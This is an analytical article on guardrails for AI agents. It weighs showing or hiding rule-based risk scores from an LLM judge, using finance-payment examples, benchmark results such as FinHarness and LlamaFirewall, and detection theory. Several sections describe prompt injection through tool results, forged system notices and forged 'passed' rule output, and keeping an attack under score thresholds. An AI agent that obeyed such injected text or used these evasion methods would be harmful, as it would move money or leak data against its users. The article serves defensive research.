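# Showing or hiding rule-based detector scores from a language-model judge

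## How rules and a judge can be connected

A guardrail is software that checks what an AI system receives or is about to do, and blocks what would cause harm. Many guardrails combine rules with a judge. A rule is a deterministic check, such as a word list, an amount threshold or a test of the order in which an AI agent (a language model that takes actions, such as sending a payment) calls its tools. A judge is a language model that reads a request, action, answer or piece of code and decides whether it is acceptable. The rules usually run first because they need very little computing, so the guardrail has a list of the matched rules and the numbers attached to them before the judge starts. The designer can include that list in the judge's prompt, use it elsewhere in the system, or discard it. This choice may affect both how much harm gets through and how much legitimate work is blocked.

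Rules always give the same result for the same input, and an engineer can trace every block to a named line. But Yang (2026) shows their limits in *AgentTrust*, a guardrail for agents' actions. An engineer debugging a server and a thief collecting passwords can issue exactly the same command, and no rule based only on that string can separate the two. Yang also tested adding a purpose-written pack to the system's 170 existing rules. Accuracy on a held-out set of realistic actions rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in three categories where the answer depends on intent (database access, monitoring traffic and software packages). Strong judges from two providers scored about 84 to 85% on the same set.

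Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, a study of attacks on websites, point out that a language model takes seconds and charges per token, which makes it too slow and too expensive to read every request to a busy service. Surface details can also sway a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from months of running judges on contracts and code, describes judges that over-reward tidy names and helpful comments and give too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs.

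### Scores, verdicts and two kinds of error

Web firewalls illustrate the vocabulary. Many run the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns that match known attacks. A rule fires when its condition holds, returning a value above zero called its magnitude. In the version that Microsoft Azure documents, a critical match contributes 5, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The firewall adds these values to get a structural score, which is a number that one rule, or a fixed formula over several rules, assigns from visible features of the case. As OWASP Core Rule Set's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. Azure's threshold is 5, so it blocks a request with one critical match, or with a warning and a notice together, but lets two notices pass. The block is a verdict, meaning a decision that a system acts on. Other guardrails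 use verdicts such as safe, uncertain and unsafe.

A false positive is a harmless case that the guardrail flags or blocks. (*False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes almost the same definition for security tools.) A false negative is a harmful case that the guardrail lets through. Studies apply these terms differently, so their error rates can rarely be compared directly. Yang, for example, counts even a mild warning on a harmless action as a false positive, and counts a dangerous action that draws only a warning as a false negative, because the action still goes ahead.

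False-negative and false-positive rates need to be read together, since a guardrail that blocks everything has no false negatives. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 108 runs in which a coding agent breaks its instructions and 108 matched runs in which it behaves. A set of 847 text-pattern rules flagged 86.1% of the bad runs and 77.8% of the good ones. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4% of the bad runs and 5.6% of the good ones. The gap in the share of alerts that are correct widens when bad runs are rare, as they are in practice. If 8.1% of runs are bad, about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct, compared with roughly 9% of the rules' alerts.

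The opposite mistake is to judge a guardrail only by how well it stops attacks. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, adapted two earlier guardrails to a finance benchmark and measured the attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the harmful action goes through. It fell to 2.8% with one and 0.9% with the other. But with either guardrail, the agent approved only 8.4% of the legitimate cases, compared with 41.1% with only its ordinary compliance prompt.

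### One payment through five arrangements

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and a clerk writes, "Pay Nordhaven Pumps 48,000 euros today, invoice attached." Three rules check the request. The first adds 0.4 because the amount is above 10,000 euros. The second adds 0.3 because "today" is on a list of urgent words. The third adds 0.6 if the agent attempts a payment before looking up the supplier, but this agent did look up the supplier, so the rule adds nothing. The structural score is the sum, 0.7, which is above the company's threshold of 0.5. The payment is genuine, because a pump has failed and the contract requires same-day payment.

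In a less obvious version of the same request, a fraudster who has broken into the clerk's mailbox asks for 9,500 euros and leaves out the word "today". The attached invoice lists a different bank account from the one in the supplier's record, but no rule compares account numbers, so the score is 0.

In the simplest arrangement, the rule's score alone determines the outcome, as in the web firewall. The rule blocks the genuine payment and lets the fraudulent one through, and no judge reads either. Only a person can correct the false alarm, by reviewing the blocked payment or rewriting the rule, and nobody catches the fraud before the money leaves. Adjusting the threshold can fix at most one of these errors. A threshold of 0.8 would let the pump payment through, but only a threshold that stops every payment would catch a case that scores 0.

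The score can instead select which cases the judge handles. Here the 48,000-euro payment goes to the judge, which reads the contract and can release the money, so the judge can correct a rule's false alarm. The fraud scores 0 and never reaches the judge. Kisielewicz and colleagues build their study around the danger that nobody examines the cases the first stage closes. Some designs let the rules both block and approve actions. *HASTE* (2026), a paper on adapting agent guardrails to new attacks, contains pseudocode in which rules block explicitly prohibited actions, immediately allow read-only and routine ones, and send the ambiguous rest to a model, which receives earlier tool results but no rule scores. In that design the judge also cannot undo a block. How much these limits hurt accuracy depends on how good the rules are. Felicia and colleagues let their 847 rules settle every step they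 scored confidently and sent only the uncertain ones to the judge. The combination caught 75.9% of the bad runs and flagged 44.4% of the good ones. It did worse than the judge alone on both measures because the judge never saw the rules' confident mistakes.

A milder form of selection uses the score to choose which model judges each case. Both invoices would then be judged, but a strong model would read the pump invoice and a cheaper, weaker one would read the fraudulent invoice, which needs the stronger model.

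The judge can also read every case without seeing the rule score, and a formula outside the prompt can then combine the two results. Suppose the rules score the genuine payment 0.7 and the fraud 0, while the judge puts the probability of harm at 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging gives 0.4 for the genuine payment and 0.45 for the fraud. Both are below 0.5, so the judge has corrected the rules' false alarm, but the rules' score of 0 has also pulled the fraud below the threshold. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a framework with several separate checks, rejects averaging for this reason and blocks as soon as any check returns a danger verdict. In the payment example, taking the higher score gives 0.7 and 0.9, which blocks both payments, because the judge can now add a block but cannot lift one. Wahi deliberately adopts that ordering in a system that approves changes to prompts, so a model's approval cannot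 override a mechanical rejection.

Such one-way formulas can increase false positives, though Yang's figures show that a confidence threshold can limit the increase. An earlier version of AgentTrust, which took the more severe of the two verdicts, missed fewer dangerous actions but raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. The later version accepts an escalation only when the judge's reported confidence is high enough. On 630 actions, this cut false negatives from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false positives at 2.1%, the same as with the rules alone. False positives could not have fallen below that rate, because a judge that can only escalate cannot remove a rule's false alarm.

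In all of these arrangements the score is hidden, meaning it stays out of the judge's prompt whether or not another part of the system uses it. A score is shown when the designer writes it into the prompt. The judge might read "amount over limit (0.40), urgency word (0.30)" next to the invoice and then make the final decision. Jia and colleagues built their finance guardrail this way and call the fired rules "evidence, not verdicts". The judge can correct the false alarm on the pump payment, and the list shows which two facts it has to explain away. For the fraud, the list is empty. The judge can still compare the account numbers, but no fired rule points to them, and it might take the empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong.

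The remaining arrangement replaces the list with a label, such as "Automated check: unsafe". The judge can still release the pump payment based on its own reading of the contract, but the label doesn't show that only a large sum and the word "today" triggered the alarm, so the judge cannot check the alarm itself. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Shahriar and colleagues, whose prompts stated that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or vulnerable. All eight models tested were susceptible to these statements. This arrangement handles the fraudulent payment worst if the software prints a label for every case, because a score of 0 then becomes the word "safe".

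A rule's silence means only that its condition did not hold. The fraud triggers nothing because nobody wrote a rule about account numbers, so the silence carries no information about them. An assurance is a tool's claim that something is safe or has passed a check, such as "bank details verified", whereas an alarm is a claim that something is wrong. Software can unintentionally give an assurance when no rule has fired. In FinHarness, a system by Jia and colleagues, the rules that score the user's messages produce the advisory label SAFE whenever the session's score is 0.1 or lower, which includes sessions in which no rule fires.

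Liu and Gao gave models C and C++ code to audit, together with notes from a program that analyses code without running it, and falsified some of the notes. False assurances that a missing safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. The notes were explicit statements about particular lines of code, so the experiments don't show how a judge would treat an empty list. But they give a designer a reason to leave rules that did not fire out of the prompt, rather than present them as evidence that nothing is wrong.

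### The case for showing and the case for hiding

No published experiment appears to have removed only the lines listing which rules fired from the judge's prompt in a working guardrail. The claims in both of the following cases therefore need indirect tests.

One argument for showing the judge the rules' output is that a rule can condense a fact the judge would otherwise have to find in a long history, such as an agent's attempt to pay a supplier before looking it up. Named rules also help with explanation, because a human reviewer can see whether the judge addressed each one, for example by noting that the sum is large but the contract requires it. Finally, a judge that receives the reason for an alarm can test it against the documents and override it, whereas it has no influence over a threshold in another part of the system. Jia and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, and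 expect the judge to correct both the rules' false positives and their false negatives. Liu and Gao's false alarms give this some support, since the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. There is not yet evidence that the same judge would do worse without the rules' output.

The main argument for hiding the scores is that it keeps the judge independent of the rules. Two checkers catch more when they fail on different cases, and a judge that relies on the rules will tend to fail where they do. A rule's mistake then counts twice, once in the score and again in the verdict that was supposed to correct it. Showing the scores also risks anchoring, a shift in judgement caused by a number or label seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated fixed texts from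 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the note was present, by up to 0.7 of a point. But those scores were deliberately uninformative, whereas a rule's score usually carries some information, so a judge may be right to move towards it. It matters whether the score helps the judge tell the pump invoice from the fraud or only makes it more suspicious of both, a distinction that detection theory makes exact.

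## A finance guardrail that shows its judge the fired rules

FinHarness, a finance guardrail that Jia and colleagues published in May 2026, includes the fired rules in its judge's prompt and leaves the decision to the judge. It guards an agent that handles loans, remittances, insurance claims and audits. Its rules score each user message and each tool call the agent is about to make. Jia and colleagues describe the design and its failures in enough detail to trace a score from the rule that produced it to the final verdict.

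### How the rules add up to a score

FinHarness's query monitor, which reads the user's messages, has two sets of rules. The first set looks at a single message. A request to override a control has a value of 0.80, more than a request that only reads data. A large sum of money and the mention of a risky financial product each have a value of 0.40. Prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace the agent's instructions, has a value of 0.85, as do appeals to authority or urgency. The second set looks for drift, a change in what the user asks for over several messages, and its five rules have values of 0.85, 0.85, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30.

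Jia and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and kept them fixed in every run. They defend the order (an injection phrase should outweigh an ordinary business cue) but don't claim that the values are the best ones. The value of 0.40 for a large sum records how serious the designers thought that cue was, not a 40% chance of fraud. This distinction matters more when the judge can see the numbers, because they look like measurements.

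A fixed formula turns the values of the rules fired by one message into a single-turn risk score. A message that asks for an override (0.80) and names a large amount (0.40) gets 0.44, a little over half the value of the override rule alone. A judge that read only this score would see a middling number and miss the request to override a control, which appears in the list of fired rules.

The session risk then carries forward from earlier messages, with a decay factor of 0.7 or 1.0. At 0.7, a risk of 0.44 shrinks to about 0.31 by the next message and 0.22 by the one after. At 1.0 it doesn't shrink, so an attacker gains nothing by chatting harmlessly for a while before making the real request.

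A separate tool monitor scores each tool call before it runs. Every tool has a standing value based on its permissions, so a tool that changes important records scores higher than one that only looks things up. Other rules fire on dangerous parameters, odd arguments, and critical changes attempted before the required verification. The standing value and these rules together determine the step risk. If the rules add nothing, the step risk equals the standing value.

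FinHarness adds up the step risks of the current call and the four before it:

window total = s(t) + s(t−1) + s(t−2) + s(t−3) + s(t−4)

GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model, judges the call while the total stays below 1.0, and the larger GPT-4o judges it once the total passes 1.0. If an agent makes a series of calls that each score 0.22, the first four total 0.88 and all go to GPT-4o mini. The fifth brings the total to 1.10 and goes to GPT-4o. The window can therefore detect a gradual build-up that no single call would reveal, but this depends on the rules covering the tools the agent uses. In a test on another benchmark, Jia and colleagues gave every unfamiliar tool a value of 0.04. Five such calls total 0.20, so a run made up of them never reaches GPT-4o, whatever the calls do.

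FinHarness thus uses its score twice, to choose the judge and to inform it.

### What the judge and the agent read

The judge's prompt follows a fixed template containing the proposed tool call, details of the task, and earlier steps that a memory module has selected as relevant. The module ranks past steps by similarity of meaning (a weight of 0.6), shared names or accounts (0.3), and whether one step supplied information to another (0.1). The prompt also includes the fired rules with their values, and the aggregate scores that summarize them. Any benefit or harm could come from either the rules or the scores, and the scores add a risk of anchoring.

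The judge replies with one of three labels. SAFE lets the call go ahead, and UNSAFE ends the task. If the label is UNCERTAIN, FinHarness writes the evidence into the agent's prompt, and the agent decides whether to continue, change its plan, refuse or pass the case to a person.

So the protected agent also reads the rules' output, sometimes before the judge runs. When the first message looks risky, the query monitor adds a warning to the agent's input without calling a language model. It did this in 53 of 107 attacks and 3 of 107 legitimate cases. About 95% of the warnings were correct, although that share would be lower in a real bank, where attacks are rare. On this benchmark, the rules that read messages clearly help distinguish attacks from legitimate cases, but they miss about half the attacks.

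### Results on 214 finance cases

These cases come from *FinVault*, a benchmark by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) that simulates 31 financial workplaces, such as a desk that reviews international transfers. It contains 107 vulnerabilities modelled on real regulatory violations. The agent can change the records in each workplace's database. An attack counts as successful if the agent's actions meet the conditions set for a vulnerability, for example by sending money after a sanctions check returns a match. Each vulnerability also has one legitimate request, which gives 107 harmless cases.

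Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the protected agent. Their main results are below, with the number of cases out of 107 in brackets.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Approved legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its compliance prompt only | 38.3% (41) | 41.1% (44) |
| GPT-4o mini as judge, without FinHarness | 26.2% (28) | 35.5% (38) |
| GPT-4o as judge, without FinHarness | 17.8% (19) | 36.4% (39) |
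| FinHarness, choosing between the two judges | 15.0% (16) | 39.3% (42) |
| FinHarness, GPT-4o judging every step | 8.4% (9) | 37.4% (40) |

The ordinary version of FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16 and lost only two approvals. GPT-4o judging alone let through 19 attacks, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.664). The routing does save money, because it called GPT-4o 138 times, compared with 646 when GPT-4o judged every step.

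The comparison closest to a test of the rules is between the two arrangements in which GPT-4o judges every step. FinHarness let through 9 attacks, and the judge alone let through 19. Jia and colleagues report p = 0.038 from McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same cases and counts only the cases where their results differ. But they tested only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The rest of FinHarness may well help GPT-4o, but a difference of ten attacks on one benchmark is weak evidence that it does.

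Two further comparisons have stronger statistical support but provide less evidence about the effect of showing scores. FinHarness with routing beat GPT-4o mini judging alone (p = 0.0075), but it also used GPT-4o for a fifth of its steps. FinHarness did better with GPT-4o at every step than with routing (p = 0.039), which shows that a stronger judge helps when the rules stay the same.

### Why 39% approval does not mean 61% false positives

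The 39.3% approval rate does not show that the guardrail blocks most honest customers, because the agent approved only 41.1% of the legitimate cases without it. The guardrail cannot have caused the 63 failures in that run. The paper's traces show agents that get stuck in repeated lookups or keep leaving out a required argument. With the guardrail, approvals fell from 44 to 42, but this is a net change, because a guardrail can block some cases and help the agent finish others.

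The verdicts measure false alarms more directly. On legitimate cases, FinHarness labelled 5.0% of steps UNSAFE, 26.4% UNCERTAIN and 68.6% SAFE. In 13 of these cases, the agent read an uncertain warning and correctly went ahead. The share of legitimate cases that FinHarness stops is probably higher than 5%, because a case has several steps and an UNSAFE verdict on any of them can stop it. The two other guardrails that Jia and colleagues adapted, GuardAgent and InferAct, both stopped a larger share of cases than of steps. GuardAgent labelled 23.6% of legitimate steps UNSAFE and stopped 68 of the 107 legitimate cases, while InferAct labelled 43.1% UNSAFE and stopped 87.

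Yang and colleagues do measure false positives per case, as the share of legitimate requests that a detector flags. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 61.1% of the attacks in FinVault and flagged 29.9% of the legitimate requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 22.1% of the attacks and flagged 12.2% of the legitimate requests. These false-positive rates can't be compared with FinHarness's approval rates, because a classifier that flags nothing would score 0% however often the agent got stuck.

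### What the comparison leaves mixed together

FinHarness adds four things to GPT-4o judging alone, namely the rules, a memory of earlier steps, the rule output in the judge's prompt, and warnings in the agent's prompt. Jia and colleagues did not test these additions separately, so nobody can tell the effect of showing the judge the rule output from the effect of warning the agent.

Jia and colleagues' records suggest that the agent accounts for much of the safety gain. With GPT-4o mini judging alone, the judge stopped 40 attacks and the agent refused 9 by itself. With FinHarness, the judge stopped 26 and the agent refused 32. The number of cases passed to a person also rose, from 15 to 22. Jia and colleagues present this shift as an intended effect of returning the evidence to the agent. A large part of the safety gain may therefore have nothing to do with what the judge reads.

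A variant in which the judge checks each call after it has run supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o judging alone this way left attack success at 38.3%, the same as with no guardrail, because its objections usually came too late. FinHarness, with its judge also running after each call, held attack success to 19.6%. Its judge was just as late, so the warnings that reach the agent before its first tool call are a likely explanation, though the memory module might also have contributed.

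The gap between FinHarness and the strong judge was also smaller on a larger set of 856 attack traces, which the benchmark supplies without matching legitimate cases. On these, 20.1% of attacks succeeded against FinHarness with routing, 22.1% against GPT-4o alone and 24.1% against GPT-4o mini alone. The agent refused by itself in 22.1% of the traces with FinHarness and in 13.2% with GPT-4o as the only judge. Jia and colleagues did not test the more expensive version, with GPT-4o at every step, on this set, so the evidence for its advantage comes only from the 107 attacks in the table.

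Jia and colleagues also ran each case only once. They set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers, but a single run doesn't show how much the results would change with different prompt wording or another version of the model. With 107 cases, each case accounts for almost a percentage point, and they advise caution about differences below five points.

The models were old by the time the paper came out. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and plans to withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from its service for developers on 14 January 2027. When Jia and colleagues replaced the stronger judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, attack success was 13.1% with FinHarness and 15.0% with the judge alone, a difference of two cases. Approval was 35.5% and 29.9%, respectively.

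Newer models could change the result in either direction. A better judge might find the suspicious facts without a list, or it might make better use of the list. A better agent leaves fewer attacks for any guardrail to stop. In FinVault's tests, with eight attack techniques and no guardrail, 37.6% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Those tests used a different set of attacks than the table's 107, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but replacing the agent seems to have reduced successful attacks about as much as adding the whole harness.

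### When the judge disagrees with the rules

There is some evidence that FinHarness's judge corrects the rules in both directions, as Jia and colleagues intended.

The best examples of harm that the rules missed come from 53 financial cases that Jia and colleagues took from Agent-SafetyBench, a general benchmark. They found injected instructions in 16 of the 26 supposedly harmless cases. In one, the user asks for the details of a GitHub account, and the account's profile text contains an instruction to look up all the payees at the user's bank and email the list to a stranger. The query monitor's injection rule checks the user's messages, but this instruction arrived in a tool's reply, so the rule had nothing to match. The bank lookup scored 0.04, and the window total was 0.08.

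GPT-4o mini still blocked the lookup, because searching for payees had nothing to do with a question about GitHub. The rules scored no step above 0.04 in any of the 16 cases. The unprotected agent leaked data in four of them. With FinHarness, the judge blocked three of those four, and in the other the agent refused after reading a warning. So the low scores did not make the judge overlook the risk in these cases. That is encouraging, but there were only four leaks to stop, and a bank lookup in the middle of a GitHub question is an easy mismatch to notice. Jia and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o mini would have done on the same cases without the scores, and it might have done just as well.

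The routing records are more informative about false alarms. The tool rules pushed 86 of 423 legitimate steps (20.3%) and 52 of 262 attack steps (19.8%) over the threshold of 1.0, so the window total was no use for telling attacks from legitimate steps on this benchmark. Jia and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that escalation follows the riskiness of the tools and not the benchmark's labels, which is fair, since moving money is risky whoever asks for it. Yet the judges labelled only 5.0% of legitimate steps UNSAFE. Even if all of those verdicts fell on escalated steps, the judges must have declined to block roughly three quarters of the legitimate steps that the rules had escalated, so they were not simply repeating the score.

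FinHarness fails most clearly on direct injection, in which the attacker writes out the forbidden tool call and asks the agent to run it. It let through 6 of 24 such attacks, while GPT-4o mini alone let through 2. The 24 runs come from three scripts, each replayed eight times, so one or two unusual scripts could account for the difference.

Jia and colleagues blame the regression partly on the stronger judge, which they think sometimes gives too much weight to the block of fired signals. Their trace of one attack is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The attacker, posing as a colleague, says that the team has found a data entry error in an audit finding and supplies a ready-made call to "correct" the record. The first call scored 0.6, and the cheap judge let it through. The window total passed 1.0 at the next step, and GPT-4o then judged two more edits and the final report. Its prompt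 included a warning that risk had been building up, but it labelled all three steps SAFE, reasoning that they fitted the user's wish to correct a routine record.

A judge that gave too much weight to the alarms would have blocked these calls, but GPT-4o discounted the alarms and relied on the attacker's explanation. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the block of signals also contained task details, including the reason for the edit, which the attacker had written. If "signals" means everything in the block, the judge did rely on it too heavily, but its error came from the attacker's sentence rather than the rule values. Hiding the rule values would hardly have helped here, but keeping user-supplied text clearly separate from the guardrail's own output might have.

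In another direct-injection trace, both the rules and the judge were too lenient. The attacker asked for executives' pay data as part of an audit that did not cover pay. The first attempt scored 0.22, and GPT-4o mini called it consistent with standard procedure. The agent then spent several steps repairing missing arguments, while the judge's verdicts alternated between SAFE and UNCERTAIN. If every step had scored 0.22, the fifth would have pushed the total past 1.0 and gone to GPT-4o, but the total never passed 1.0 in ten recorded decisions. The agent got the data on its sixth step. Jia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a simple rule for such cases that would reject any ready-made tool call in a user's message before a judge reads it.

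FinHarness did much better against attacks that its rules describe. GPT-4o mini alone let through 10 of 16 attacks based on emotional pressure, and FinHarness let through 3. For forged documents, the numbers were 18 and 4 out of 56. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement on emotional pressure to the overlap between those attacks and the rules for urgency, claimed earlier approval and phrases such as "as discussed". They add that these rules also fire on honest messages. The pattern fits the idea that pointing out such cues helps a judge, but the agent also read the cues, and some of the attack groups are tiny.

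### The same warnings as advice and as a block

Jia and colleagues also ran LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail from Meta, on the 214 finance cases. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrail's two main defences against injected instructions. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier trained on the typical wording of attempts to override a model's instructions. AlignmentCheck asks a large language model whether the agent's latest action still serves the user's original goal.

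PromptGuard let through all 311 tool steps in the attack cases. The attacks relied on false authority, forged documents and confused identities, and contained none of the wording that PromptGuard recognises. AlignmentCheck, to which Jia and colleagues had added a note about financial threats, flagged 158 of the 311 steps for human review and none for blocking. The test was automated and no human was available to review the flagged steps, so Jia and colleagues reported two ways of handling them.

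In the first version, a request for review became advice to the agent. Attack success was 40.2%, slightly above the 38.3% without a guardrail, and approval rose to 50.5%. The advice apparently helped stalled legitimate cases proceed but didn't stop attacks. In the second version, any request for review ended the task. Attack success fell to 5.6% and approval to 26.2%.

The blocking figures come from the logs of the advice run rather than a separate run. Of the 43 attacks that succeeded in that run, 37 contained at least one request for review, so blocking would leave 6 successful attacks. Of the 54 approved legitimate cases, 26 contained such a request, so blocking would leave 28 approved. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the count includes requests made at any point in the case. If some requests came only after the harmful call, the real attack success rate would be higher than 5.6%.

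The warnings were identical in both versions, so the whole difference, 34.6 points of attack success and 24.3 points of approval, comes from how much authority the system gave them. This comparison doesn't test whether a judge should see fired rules, because LlamaFirewall's advice went to the agent and no further judge was involved. But it does matter when comparing a guardrail that shows scores with one that acts on them directly, because a change in authority can easily hide the effect of showing the score.

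How much blocking disrupts legitimate work also depends on the setting. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted any flag as a block when they tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with instructions hidden in tool results. They too worked from recorded runs. Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 42.7%. On the finance cases, blocking lowered approval by about 15 points compared with no guardrail. AlignmentCheck flagged 80 of 416 legitimate steps there (19%), and because one flag was enough to end a case, it would have stopped nearly half of the cases the agent had approved.

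FinHarness falls between the blocking and advisory versions of LlamaFirewall, since an UNSAFE verdict blocks and an UNCERTAIN verdict advises. With routing, it let through more attacks than the blocking version (15.0% versus 5.6%, p = 0.019) but approved 13.1 percentage points more of the legitimate cases. FinHarness's advice was also associated with many more refusals by the agent, whereas LlamaFirewall's advice did not change attack success. An agent may respond better to named reasons than to a general doubt about its last step, but the warnings differed in timing as well as wording, and the experiment was not designed to compare them.

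### Forged rule output

When the judge's prompt contains rule output, an attacker can try to imitate it. An invoice might include a sentence in FinHarness's format saying that the supplier check has passed and the session risk is 0.00. FinHarness generates the real fields itself, but its judge also reads text from the user or from documents. Jia and colleagues name this imitation as a risk they did not test. None of their attacks was designed by someone who knew the rules, the threshold or the format.

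Related attacks do work on agents. One of the eight techniques in FinVault forges system notices, such as a message saying that a director has approved an exception and that the agent should skip the limit check. Yang and colleagues tested this technique on models acting as agents without a guardrail, and report that it succeeded in 48.6% of attempts against GPT-4o, 64.5% against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and 3.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge whose only job is to look for trouble might be harder to fool, and the differences between models suggest that the choice of judge would matter a great deal.

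A forged "passed" seems more dangerous than a forged alarm, because it would directly serve the attacker's purpose and because false assurances misled the models in Liu and Gao's experiments. If a guardrail never prints assurances, any line saying that a check has passed must be forged, and a simple rule could look for such lines.

Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can target AlignmentCheck too. They limit its prompt to the user's goal and the agent's reasoning and actions, leaving out tool results, and they scan that material with PromptGuard first. Leaving out tool results blocks the most obvious way to insert a forged line, but it would also deprive a finance judge of the invoice or contract it needs to check an alarm. PromptGuard flagged none of the 311 finance steps, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a forged score written in ordinary business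 language.

An attacker who knows the rules might evade them without forging anything. Paraphrasing can avoid the listed words, and spreading an attack over enough steps can keep it under the threshold. If the last five calls average less than 0.20, their total stays below 1.0, and GPT-4o mini judges each one with only weak signals in its prompt.

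## What detection theory predicts

Probability theory cannot show how the list of fired rules affected FinHarness's judge, but it does put an upper limit on how much such a list can help. It also predicts a different pattern of false positives and false negatives for each way of using the list, which an experimenter can look for.

### What a fired rule adds to the text

The judge that reads the pump invoice sees "48,000 euros" and "today", and two of the company's rules react to exactly those facts. Anyone who has the request and the rules can work out what the two rules will return, so their output reveals nothing about the payment beyond what the request reveals. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: no calculation on a text can add to the information that the text contains about the world. If H is whether the case is harmful, T is the text,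 and R is the output of a rule that uses only T, then

I(H; T, R) = I(H; T)

where I(H; T) is the amount that T reveals about H.

A rule can add information if it uses something the judge lacks. The third payment rule checks the agent's log for a supplier lookup, which adds information if the judge's prompt leaves out the log. In FinHarness, the rules on urgent wording, injection phrases and large sums repeat what the current message contains, but the drift rules also use earlier messages, which reach the judge only as a digest of fired rules. The window total covers five calls, while the judge sees at most two earlier steps. A rule's word list can also add information, such as which product codes the bank classes as high-risk, that the judge may not have.

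A missing input can matter more than the quality of the judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges of very different prices look for unsupported claims, with and without the source text. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing would give 0.5. A source text provides far more information than a permission flag, so a single rule with access to a hidden log should help much less.

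The inequality applies to a judge that reads perfectly. A real judge can overlook the word "today" in a long history, and a fired rule may help by pointing to it. When Kumar and colleagues placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the judge's recall (the share of real errors it found) dropped by 2 to 5 percentage points. A list of fired rules might recover a few points of recall in a crowded prompt, but probably almost none in a prompt with one short invoice.

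A perfect reader could also ignore useless additions, so extra text would never hurt it. Real judges don't have this protection. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside the article, and the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. (Precision here is the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error.)

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

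The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in a harmful case divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless one. A ratio above 1 raises suspicion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The counts for FinHarness's query monitor (warnings in 53 of 107 attacks and 3 of 107 legitimate cases) give

warning: (53/107) ÷ (3/107) ≈ 17.7

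no warning: (54/107) ÷ (104/107) ≈ 0.52

So a warning is strong evidence of an attack, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety. The 17.7 is rough because it depends on three legitimate cases. With five, it would have been 10.6, and with one, 53.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Half the benchmark's cases are attacks, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and a warning raises them to 17.7 to 1, a risk of 95%. In a bank where 1% of cases are attacks, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same warning raises the risk to only about 15%. If there is no warning, the risk falls from 50% to 34% on the benchmark and from 1% to about 0.5% in the bank.

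The judge therefore needs the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful, to interpret a warning. Stating this rate in the prompt may not be enough. In *Represented but misread* (2026), base models (language models not yet trained to be assistants) shifted their judgements by only 6% to 51% of the amount expected if they had fully used the stated rate.

A rule's score doesn't give the probability that a flagged message is an attack. FinHarness scores an injection phrase 0.85 wherever it runs, but that probability changes with the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are attacks. Jia and colleagues don't publish likelihood ratios for single rules. If this rule had a ratio of 17.7, its score of 0.85 would match the probability only where about 24% of messages were attacks.

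FinHarness's formula doesn't treat the magnitudes as probabilities either. It takes the highest of three numbers: the injection value, the urgency value, and a weighted sum of the other message rules. A message that triggers only the large-sum rule scores 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. A message with both an injection phrase and urgent pressure scores 0.85, the same as a message with only one. If the scores were probabilities, two independent pieces of evidence would give a higher score than one. A designer who wants the judge to weigh a rule properly might do better to show it how often the rule fires on harmful and on harmless cases.

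Even a correct likelihood ratio can mislead a judge that has already read the message. Suppose the judge has already raised its risk estimate by the right amount because of urgent wording. The urgency rule then adds no new evidence, so its remaining likelihood ratio is 1. If the judge multiplies by 17.7 again, it counts the same evidence twice. In the bank with 1% attacks, the first multiplication gives the correct risk of 15%, and the second raises it to 76%.

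### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version, in which the decision-maker reduces each case to one number (here, a level of suspicion) and flags the case if the number exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Harmful cases get higher numbers on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. If both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation, the sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their averages divided by that standard deviation.

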